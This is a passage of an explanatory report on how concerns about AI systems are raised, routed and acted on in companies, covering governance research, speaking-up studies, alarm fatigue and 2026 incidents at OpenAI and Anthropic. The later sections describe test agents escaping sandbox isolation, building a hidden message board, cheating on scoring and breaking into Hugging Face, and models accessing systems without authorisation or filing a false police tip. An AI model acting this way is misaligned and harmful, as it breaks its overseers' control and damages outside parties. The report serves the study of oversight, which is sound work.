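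Some companies appoint their champions formally. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* includes a case study of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company where executives choose "data stewards" in each part of the business. The stewards receive special training and help their teams with AI impact assessments. A separate group of engineers, policy staff and risk staff, which began informally, now meets monthly to review new uses of AI. TELUS supplied this account itself, so it is better evidence of how a company can organise champions than of whether they catch problems.

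### Staff without authority, and officers with a veto

The idea that this work depends on personal influence predates most of the current rules. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars. They called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they lacked the authority to require changes and had to persuade teams to make them. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

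The risk was also personal. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who spotted a problem just before or after a launch, and he would then have had to act as a whistleblower without protection. Fear also keeps some employees silent, though others stay silent for different reasons.

Reorganisations also did damage, because ethics staff relied on knowing which engineer would listen and which manager could find the money for a new dataset. A reshuffle could undo months of work spent building those contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. When an officer's influence depends on personal contacts, a reorganisation can remove it even if nobody intends to weaken oversight.

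Only a small minority of interviewees described a mandatory review. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers at large technology firms about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The researchers approached more than 150 people for interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may miss the companies with the strictest secrecy.

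Later studies support much of this. Nahar and colleagues found the same gap between committed staff and indifferent colleagues, and Jarvers was doing the translation work alone three years after the earlier paper's fieldwork. The later studies add little about reorganisations or career risks, so the evidence on both is still mostly from 2023.

The clearest change is in formal authority. Interviewees in 2023 expected regulation to make leaders take the work seriously, and in some German public agencies the law has given some officers real power. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Officers or small units for data protection, cybersecurity and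 accessibility often stood apart from the rest of the organisation and could veto projects. AI mostly went through these older structures, and only one of the six officials reported an AI-specific body with formal authority.

An officer with a veto does not have to persuade everyone, but still has to hear about the project. In these agencies, project teams called in the officers at particular moments, such as the start of a project, the introduction of a new kind of data or a move from trial to internal use. This arrangement was closer to a defined trigger than to pure discretion, although the team still had to recognise that a change was relevant. Oversight generally stopped after approval.

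Relations between teams and governance officers were often adversarial, and some officials described "self-censorship", in which teams cut back a project before showing it to the officers. This can be a good result when a team drops a risky feature that the officer would have asked it to remove. But teams may also drop useful features, and the officer never learns what they considered. Officials who had worked in mixed steering teams or in informal networks of AI specialists reported smoother projects.

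Six interviews are too few to represent the German public sector, and Schmitz and colleagues recruited all six interviewees through a course on AI in government that Schmitz coordinated. People who sign up for such a course are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, yet only one of the six reported a dedicated body.

Outside regulated areas, a safeguard can depend on what one developer thought reasonable. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 AI systems in actual use, based on interviews of about 45 minutes with practitioners. Most were subject to at least some regulation. Two had nothing stricter than "ad-hoc practice", the paper's term for safeguards decided on by a developer or user. One of these two systems gives students feedback on their quiz answers. If a piece of feedback scores too low on a safety check, it goes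 to the teacher instead of the student. This is a defined trigger, but the developer chose both the checks and the thresholds.

Most of the practitioners in Jorgensen and colleagues' study could not point to any best-practice guidelines for AI governance. The researchers also found no standard answer on whether the chief technology officer or the chief risk officer should be in control. They recruited participants partly through personal networks and referrals, and organisations with something to hide were unlikely to volunteer.

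### What the surveys can and cannot count

A larger survey gives some idea of how unclear responsibility for AI is. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people in those and related fields for its 2026 AI poll. Asked who would bear ultimate responsibility for AI, 28 per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer and 13 per cent the chief information security officer, while 20 per cent did not know, according to *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026).

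The answers on emergencies are more worrying. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 39 per cent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56 per cent did not know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident. Some of these organisations may have a process that the respondent hadn't seen, but auditors and security staff are among the people one would expect to know about it. The percentages are best read as rough, because ISACA sells AI qualifications and its announcements don't explain how it chose the respondents. They also don't measure how many organisations have rehearsed a shutdown.

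The IAPP published its survey's method, but the survey dates from spring 2024 and Credo AI has a commercial interest in the subject. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered. Only 39 per cent said their organisation had an AI governance committee, and 64 per cent thought the budget was too small for the organisation's obligations and aims. Ten of 671 respondents expected to need no more staff in the following year. Most AI governance teams were small, but the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* puts teams of one to ten people in a single band, so its figures don't distinguish a lone officer from a team of ten.

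The interviews and the workshop are good evidence of how oversight depends on individuals, because researchers found it relying on personal effort in settings as different as a ten-person start-up and some of the largest technology firms. They cannot show how common this is, because the samples are tiny and the researchers recruited participants through courses, referrals and their own workplaces. Organisations where nobody does this work are especially easy to miss, since they have no officer to interview.

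## How a person decides whether to raise a concern

Someone who finds a possible problem in an AI system usually can't tell yet whether it is real, so reporting it is a gamble. She may prevent some harm and get some credit if she is right, but if she is wrong, she will have wasted her colleagues' time and perhaps damaged her reputation a little. Her employer has different things to gain and lose from the report, so a warning can get lost even when everyone behaves sensibly.

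### Two thresholds for one report

Take the invented engineer who found that a model had edited its own activity log. Let p be the probability she gives to the problem being real, b the personal benefit of being right, and c the personal cost of a false alarm. Silence counts as zero. On average, reporting is worth pb − (1 − p)c to her, which is positive when

p > c/(b + c).

The company's sum has the same form. A needless check costs it C, mostly in staff time. If the problem is real, the check averts harm worth H, after subtracting the cost of the check. The company therefore wants to hear about anything for which

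p > C/(H + C).

These figures are invented to illustrate the gap. If c is 1 and b is 9, the engineer reports when she thinks the chance of a real problem is above 10 per cent. If C is 1 and H is 199, the company wants a report whenever the chance is above 0.5 per cent. The engineer's units need not match the company's, because each threshold depends only on the ratio between its own two values.

Suppose she puts the chance at 3 per cent. Reporting is worth 0.03 × 9 − 0.97 × 1 = −0.7 to her, so she says nothing. The same report is worth 0.03 × 199 − 0.97 × 1 = +5 to the company. If a hundred engineers each have a doubt like this, about three of them will have found a real problem. By checking every case, the company would waste 97 units and avert harm worth 597. Instead it hears about none of them, and a manager who reviewed any one case would find a sensible employee who correctly thought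 it was probably a bug.

Her threshold depends on both b and c. If a false alarm did her only a tenth as much harm, she would report once she was about 1 per cent sure. If she believed that managers act on only one report in three, and being right was worth nothing to her unless they acted, b would fall from 9 to 3 and she would wait until she was 25 per cent sure. The company would have to cut c, the harm a false alarm does her, by more than 95 per cent to bring her threshold down to its own by that change alone.

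If an engineer would feel terrible about a preventable disaster, her conscience gives her a large b, whatever her employer offers. But the company's threshold may be too high for everyone else, because H counts only the harm that the company cares about. If a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital would want a report at a lower probability than the company would.

### What research on silence has found

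Few people do this arithmetic at their desks, but they seem to weigh much the same things. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. The most common fear, which 30 per cent mentioned, was of getting a label such as "troublemaker". Another 27.5 per cent feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 22.5 per cent feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. These are all personal costs. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, which lowers the benefit. (Many gave more than one reason.)

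The fear of a label is harder to fit into the formula, because people who turn out to be right can get one too. The harm it does them has to be subtracted from b. If that harm is as large as the benefit of being right, b is zero, and reporting isn't worthwhile even for someone who is certain. Milliken and her co-authors compare the decision to this kind of expected-value calculation, but they add that frightened people tend to overestimate the chance of a bad outcome. Staff may therefore expect punishment even from an employer that never punishes anyone.

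All 40 interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered to talk about speaking to their bosses, so 34 out of 40 is a poor estimate for workers in general. Most of the problems they described were ordinary, such as an incompetent colleague or a badly run process. The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages.

Some people stay silent without first weighing the consequences of speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, then surveyed people elsewhere to see how common these beliefs were. In two further studies, they developed survey measures for five of the beliefs and found that these helped predict silence even after accounting for other factors. One of the five is that speaking up harms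 a career. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's explanation that speaking up can also seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An engineer who feels this way may see her silence as good manners, so a promise not to punish her wouldn't address her reason for keeping quiet.

Part of the link between belief and behaviour may come from asking the same person about both. In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, Starbuck (2016) retested the beliefs and found that they predicted employees' own accounts of how much they spoke up far better than they predicted supervisors' accounts.

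Personal benefit and personal risk also seem to affect different behaviours. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only −0.15 between speaking up and staying silent. If silence were just the absence of speaking up, the figure would be close to −1. People's belief that they could make a difference was more strongly related to how much they spoke up than to how much they held back. The reverse was true of psychological safety, the belief that speaking up won't bring punishment or humiliation. *When is silence golden?* (2022), another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern.

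An employee can therefore offer suggestions every week and still keep quiet about the one thing that frightens her. A head of safety who judges the team's openness by how much people talk in meetings could easily miss this. Asking for more ideas probably won't get her to raise that concern unless raising it also becomes safer.

Much of this research is correlational, but Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment as well as two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports their finding that feeling powerless leads people to withhold concerns. The effect was weaker when their supervisor was open to hearing concerns.

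Burnout may also affect whether people raise concerns. Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that burnout was more closely related to silence than to speaking up. Exhaustion may stop people from reporting concerns, or keeping quiet may exhaust them, and these correlations can't show which. If exhaustion does cause silence, the days before a launch are a bad time to rely on staff to volunteer their doubts.

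### What AI workers report

The evidence on AI companies themselves is thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey, and the article doesn't say how many people answered or how the agency found them, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

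Even if the 82 per cent figure were accurate, it would not mean that most concerns go unreported. Someone who has had 20 concerns over several years, with a one in ten chance of keeping quiet about each, has an 88 per cent chance of having kept quiet at least once. A company would learn more by asking staff about their most recent concern and what they did about it.

The answers about equity point to a cost of raising concerns that ordinary employees rarely face on the same scale. If a report delays a valuable launch, every colleague who holds shares may lose money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research showing that people are more inclined to be dishonest as a group when they share the reward. It also warns that staff may censor themselves because a record of a known danger could be used against the company in court, or because they are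 unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow.

In September 2026 the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* described interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name problems in their systems, such as unfair automated decisions, but lacked the authority or support to act. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". By contrast, Nahar and colleagues found in 2023 that data scientists thought their projects raised no concerns. Both can be true of the same company. Training helps people who see no problem, but it does little for people who see one and expect to be penalised for mentioning it.

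Dismissal is only the most visible risk of raising a concern. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with people inside frontier companies. Many did not know about the internal channels or did not trust them, and one expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026, so its staff can at least see what the company promises to protect. Such a policy, like legal protection, can reduce the fear of retaliation, but it can't stop a team lead from finding an employee who raises concerns tiresome.

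Staff also learn the risks of raising a concern by watching what happens to others. Several of Milliken's interviewees had decided to keep quiet after seeing how a boss treated a colleague. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is right may still become more careful about what they raise.

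A better survey may come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, and Coventry University. They have invited staff at six frontier developers to answer questions about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI has promised a report.

### From one decision to the whole path

The engineer's decision to report is one step in a longer process. The table gives invented probabilities for the first five steps, from noticing a problem to a decision to act on it. The last column shows the effect of a defined trigger, such as a rule that any edit to an activity log is reported to the head of safety.

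| Step | Left to judgement | With a defined trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She judges it serious | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| She reports it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The report reaches a person with authority | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| That person decides to act | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All five steps work | about 21% | about 32% |

The trigger raises the second figure only to 0.9, because she still has to recognise that the rule applies. Success becomes 1.5 times as likely, but about two in three real warnings still fail. The rule might also make reporting easier, since she can say she is only following procedure. If that raised the third figure to 0.9 as well, the overall chance of success would be about 41 per cent.

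Multiplying the figures like this is correct only if each one is the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps worked. Average figures for each step can mislead, because the same conditions often affect several steps. Suppose that in half of a company's teams, people report 95 per cent of the problems they judge serious, and team leads pass on 95 per cent of those reports. In the other half, staff are frightened and report 45 per cent, and their leads pass on 65 per cent. The company's averages are 0.7 and 0.8, as in the table. But the whole path works about 34 per cent of the time in the first half and 11 per cent in the second, a difference that a director who saw only the averages would miss.

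The benefit of the trigger may also be smaller than the table shows, because the extra cases it brings in are ones the engineer would have dismissed, and the head of safety may find them unconvincing too. If she acts on only 35 per cent of them, the total rises to about 26 per cent instead of 32.

Extra witnesses help less when they share a reason to stay silent. If three people each had an independent 70 per cent chance of reporting a problem, at least one would do so 97 per cent of the time. But when all three fear the same boss, the chance of a report may be little higher than with one witness. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about staying silent, 26 said that co-workers knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

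### When there are too many alarms

The calculation so far supports reporting much more often, but somebody has to read the reports. At a threshold of 0.5 per cent, 199 out of every 200 borderline reports are false alarms, and a head of safety who spends her mornings reading them may be skimming by the time the real one arrives.

Automatic rules can produce far more alarms than nervous engineers do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, a million such actions produce 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers may then skim the alarms, or their team may weaken the check. The rule about log edits could produce nearly as many false alarms. If a harmless software bug causes the edits in two out of 300 runs, the head of safety would receive about 6,700 reports from a million runs.

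Security teams and hospitals have long known this problem as alert or alarm fatigue, in which people faced with too many false alarms stop giving each one proper attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. According to *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), published studies have found that clinicians override 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts, and that 86 to 99 per cent of alerts from clinical monitoring systems are false. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) puts the share of false alerts at 74 to 99 per cent in remote monitoring of patients in Britain's health service, where many systems use fixed thresholds. The override figures are harder to interpret, because a tired clinician may also override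 an alert that was right.

Alarm fatigue raises the company's own threshold. The figure of 0.5 per cent assumed that every needless check loses the company one unit, however many checks there are. If a flood of reports makes that loss ten times as large, because each needless check takes attention away from other warnings, C rises to 10 and H falls to 190. The threshold is then 5 per cent, and the engineer who kept quiet about her 3 per cent doubt acted in the company's interest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study of human approval for AI agents' actions, likewise found that safety is highest when only some actions are sent to a reviewer, because the reviewer tires.

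Experienced people are also good at judging which warnings to dismiss. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting security alerts, describes systems that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close. These systems reduced the workload and missed few real threats, so the analysts could hardly have closed the wrong alerts often. But such systems can fail on unfamiliar patterns and need a long record of past cases. The same may be true of human experts in AI safety, who have far fewer confirmed cases to learn from than security analysts do.

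Engineers can also repair noisy rules. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a gaming platform where more than ten thousand rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. Automatic filtering cut that to about 15,000. Engineers also adopted nearly a hundred proposed changes to the rules, which removed more than 50,000 false alerts a day. They could do this because the system's record of false alarms showed which rules were causing them.

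An expert who screens reports after they arrive can use all her experience, and she doesn't face the consequences a junior engineer would for raising a false alarm. If she wrongly dismisses the engineer's report of a log entry on Thursday, the report stays on record, and a colleague can reopen it on Friday when a second model does the same thing. But nobody can connect the two incidents if the engineer never reports the first.

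## Warnings that did not reach the people in charge in 2026

OpenAI staff noticed warning signs at least twice in the weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated similar activity and advised that the test could continue. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a week the agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

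Nearly everything public about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from its technical report on the incident and a shorter post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### From the first sighting to the break-in

The agents were AI models that OpenAI was training or testing, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. In many of these runs, OpenAI had given them no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they fetched software packages from a shared server. On 12 May one agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

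Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it did next.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was checking computers in the research network for ways to connect to them. Responders traced this to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the shared server to leave messages for each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before, but it is unclear whether the responders knew that.

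Late on 4 July the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the server. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

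By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they connected the attack to OpenAI's own agents.

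### Where each warning stopped

The table sets these events against the six steps of a warning. "Routing" is the fourth step, getting the report to someone with authority.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Where the path seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there was forbidden internet access | Not published | Judging, reporting or routing |
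| 27 June | Test agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network | Advised that the run could continue | Judging, or deciding if the on-call staff had the final say |
| 5 July | Someone had taken control of the server | Took it offline, repaired and rebuilt it | Routing: the facts about the message board did not reach the leaders |
| 7 July | The same | Resumed the tests | Deciding, on incomplete information |
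| 8 to 18 July | Apparently nothing about the agents' new activity | Nothing | Noticing |
| 19 July | There was unusual activity on accounts linked to the server | Began stopping the tests | It mostly worked, within hours |

The late May sighting is the hardest to explain. The team may have taken it for ordinary reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in training, so people who see it every week may stop mentioning it. Or the team may have told a manager who did not pass it on. OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated" early signs, which could apply to either explanation.

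The leaders OpenAI describes as unaware were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Research leaders may have known about the message board for weeks, in which case the warning had already been escalated in one part of the company but still had to reach another. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not fit neatly into either safety or security, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A researcher who saw agents leaving each other notes might have thought it a curious training problem, while a security engineer who saw the compromised server would have looked for a flaw to fix, and each would have seen only part of the incident.

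On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff looked into it and correctly described what the agents were doing. They judged that it did not justify stopping the run. OpenAI says that they "advised", which leaves open whether someone more senior received the advice and agreed, or whether the matter went no further than the staff on duty. The published account mentions no rule that required them to call anyone, so escalation appears to have been left largely to their discretion.

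Weekend staffing could have mattered, because 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, when fewer experienced people are usually at work. It does not explain the difference by itself, because the quicker response on 19 July also came on a Sunday.

The response on 5 July was much better. Responders found the compromise, took it seriously and repaired the server within about a day. But the leaders seem to have treated it as a break-in through one flaw, which they then closed. If they had known that agents had been finding ways to communicate and get online since May, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would find another flaw. Some of their colleagues, probably in the same department, had understood part of this eight days earlier, but the leaders did not have that information when they allowed the tests to resume.

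### The eleven days when nobody noticed

After 7 July, the problem was detection rather than escalation. Agents regained internet access just after midnight, Universal Time, on 8 July, and OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone at the company saw the new message board or the attack on Hugging Face while they were happening. Courage and good judgement about escalation would not have helped in those eleven days, because nobody had anything to escalate.

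OpenAI was not running its monitoring on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. Responders had also already received an alert about the agents on 27 June, understood much of it, and let the run continue, so another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had judged it differently.

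Once staff did take an alert seriously, they responded quickly by the standards of most organisations. The tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The response was still too slow for agents that could move from one machine to the next in minutes.

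The decision took much longer to carry out than to make. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but staff did not report until 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. They found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI also needed outside help to connect the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had evidence that the other needed. If Hugging Face had detected nothing, OpenAI would still have found the credentials but might have taken longer to understand what its agents had done with them.

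### A warning that did arrive

Some concerns did reach senior executives. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed them to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously.

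This warning passed the first four steps and failed at the fifth, when the executives made their decision. A better reporting channel would not have helped the two employees, who had already reached the right people. Unlike the other warnings, theirs described a general weakness, and they had not seen the message board. The same weakness left the July tests without monitors.

Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions. They described Sam Altman, the chief executive, as not deeply involved in security. Under OpenAI's written framework, the chief executive or a designate decides, so someone who followed it might have picked the wrong person to warn about a test in progress.

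### Slow detection at Anthropic

Anthropic also had delays in 2026, and the ones it has described were mostly delays in noticing problems. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a run. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

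About seven months had passed since that incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated first pass covered about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

No team can read that many records, so somebody has to decide in advance what the software should look for. The same problem probably contributed to another case. On 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports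 that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after it was submitted. If that is right, the company took at least 62 days to notice the tip and at most 19 more to tell the police. Nineteen days is a long time to leave a false tip in a murder case uncorrected, but most of the delay came before Anthropic found it.

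Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the cases into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

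Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents. That assessment seems fair for a form submission that a spam filter caught.

People at OpenAI saw the problem in May and June, but the information did not reach the people in charge. At Anthropic, as far as outsiders know, nobody had noticed the problem until a search found it. The obvious remedy for Anthropic is more monitoring, while OpenAI needed both better monitoring and people who would act on the findings. This comparison may be a little unfair to OpenAI, which has published more about what its staff noticed before its worst incident. An Anthropic employee could have seen something odd in January and dismissed it without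 the company's reports mentioning it.

### An outside inquiry into the agents

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

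The inquiry's independence had limits, most of which METR sets out itself. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that it was conscious while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

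Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI covered only those three subjects, and not how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI investigated. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The late May sighting fell outside the dates the inquiry covered. The advice of 27 June fell within them but was a decision by people, not agents. No outsider is known to have examined either.

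The public can therefore read some of the agents' reasons for joining the attack, in their own words, but not the on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report contains no employee reasoning at all. The May and June signs are also easy to miss. OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July and updated twice that month, does not mention them. The August report does, but its table of key events omits both the team's sighting and the 27 June alert, as does the timeline in the shorter post.

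Several questions remain open:

- Whom did the team that saw the message board in late May tell, if anyone?
- Who received the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, and could that person have overruled it?
- Did the responders on 5 July have access to the notes from 27 June, and did they read them?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July?
- Did Brockman, Stuckey or the Safety Advisory Group know about the board before 19 July?

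Who or what was at fault depends on the answers. If the May team warned a manager who did not pass the warning on, the problem was one person's judgement or incentives. If the team did not know that the security department would want to be told, the problem was poor communication between departments, and replacing the manager would not fix it. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its processes had affected the response, and California's lawsuit over the attack may reveal more.

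### How the signs looked at the time

OpenAI published two slightly different admissions on the same day. In the technical report, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter post, it writes that they "should have" done so, which comes closer to accepting fault. Press coverage went further. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, which is a fair summary. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what OpenAI conceded, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

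The signs also look much clearer now than they did then. In May the team saw one agent using the board, and nobody yet knew that hundreds of agents would use another board to plan an attack. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a scan of the network on 27 June could have looked like a normal part of the test. OpenAI's account of those weeks covers only the signs that turned out to matter. The same staff may have rightly dismissed many other alerts, and judging them fairly would require knowing how many. If most alerts were false alarms, a team that stopped a run for every odd event would probably soon have come under pressure to let runs continue.

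Even so, the 27 June decision looks poor on the facts available that day. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for these tests and relied on isolation to keep them safe. The responders had just established that the agents were communicating and were using the server to get further into the network. Those findings showed that the isolation had failed, even if no one could foresee Hugging Face. A rule to halt any run in which isolated agents communicated would have applied to what the responders had already found. OpenAI has since promised written escalation rules for this kind of behaviour.

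Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the break-in by itself. OpenAI went considerably further on 5 July, and the agents were still back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. A stop in June would have helped mainly if it had led someone senior to ask why the agents kept doing this and to keep testing paused until there was an answer.

Acting on the late May sighting might have achieved more, because OpenAI was still training the model behind most of the attack. The message board and the forbidden internet access were available to the model during part of that training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This may have made the model more likely to try the same things in July. If someone with authority had paused the training in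 May and closed off the server, the model that OpenAI tested in July might have been less inclined to break out.

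## When technical experts are overruled

Overruling means that someone with authority goes against the advice of those responsible for judging the risk. People often use the word more loosely, for cases where the experts gave no clear advice or never had the chance to give any. At least four different things can happen:

- a leader hears the advice and rejects it;
- a leader hears it but gives more weight to other data;
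- a leader cuts the review short, so the experts have less to go on;
- someone goes ahead without the review.

There is a reported case of each at OpenAI or its partner Microsoft. Lawsuits and former employees have made an unusual amount of OpenAI's decision-making public, so these cases don't show that the two companies overrule experts more than others do.

### Rejected advice and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

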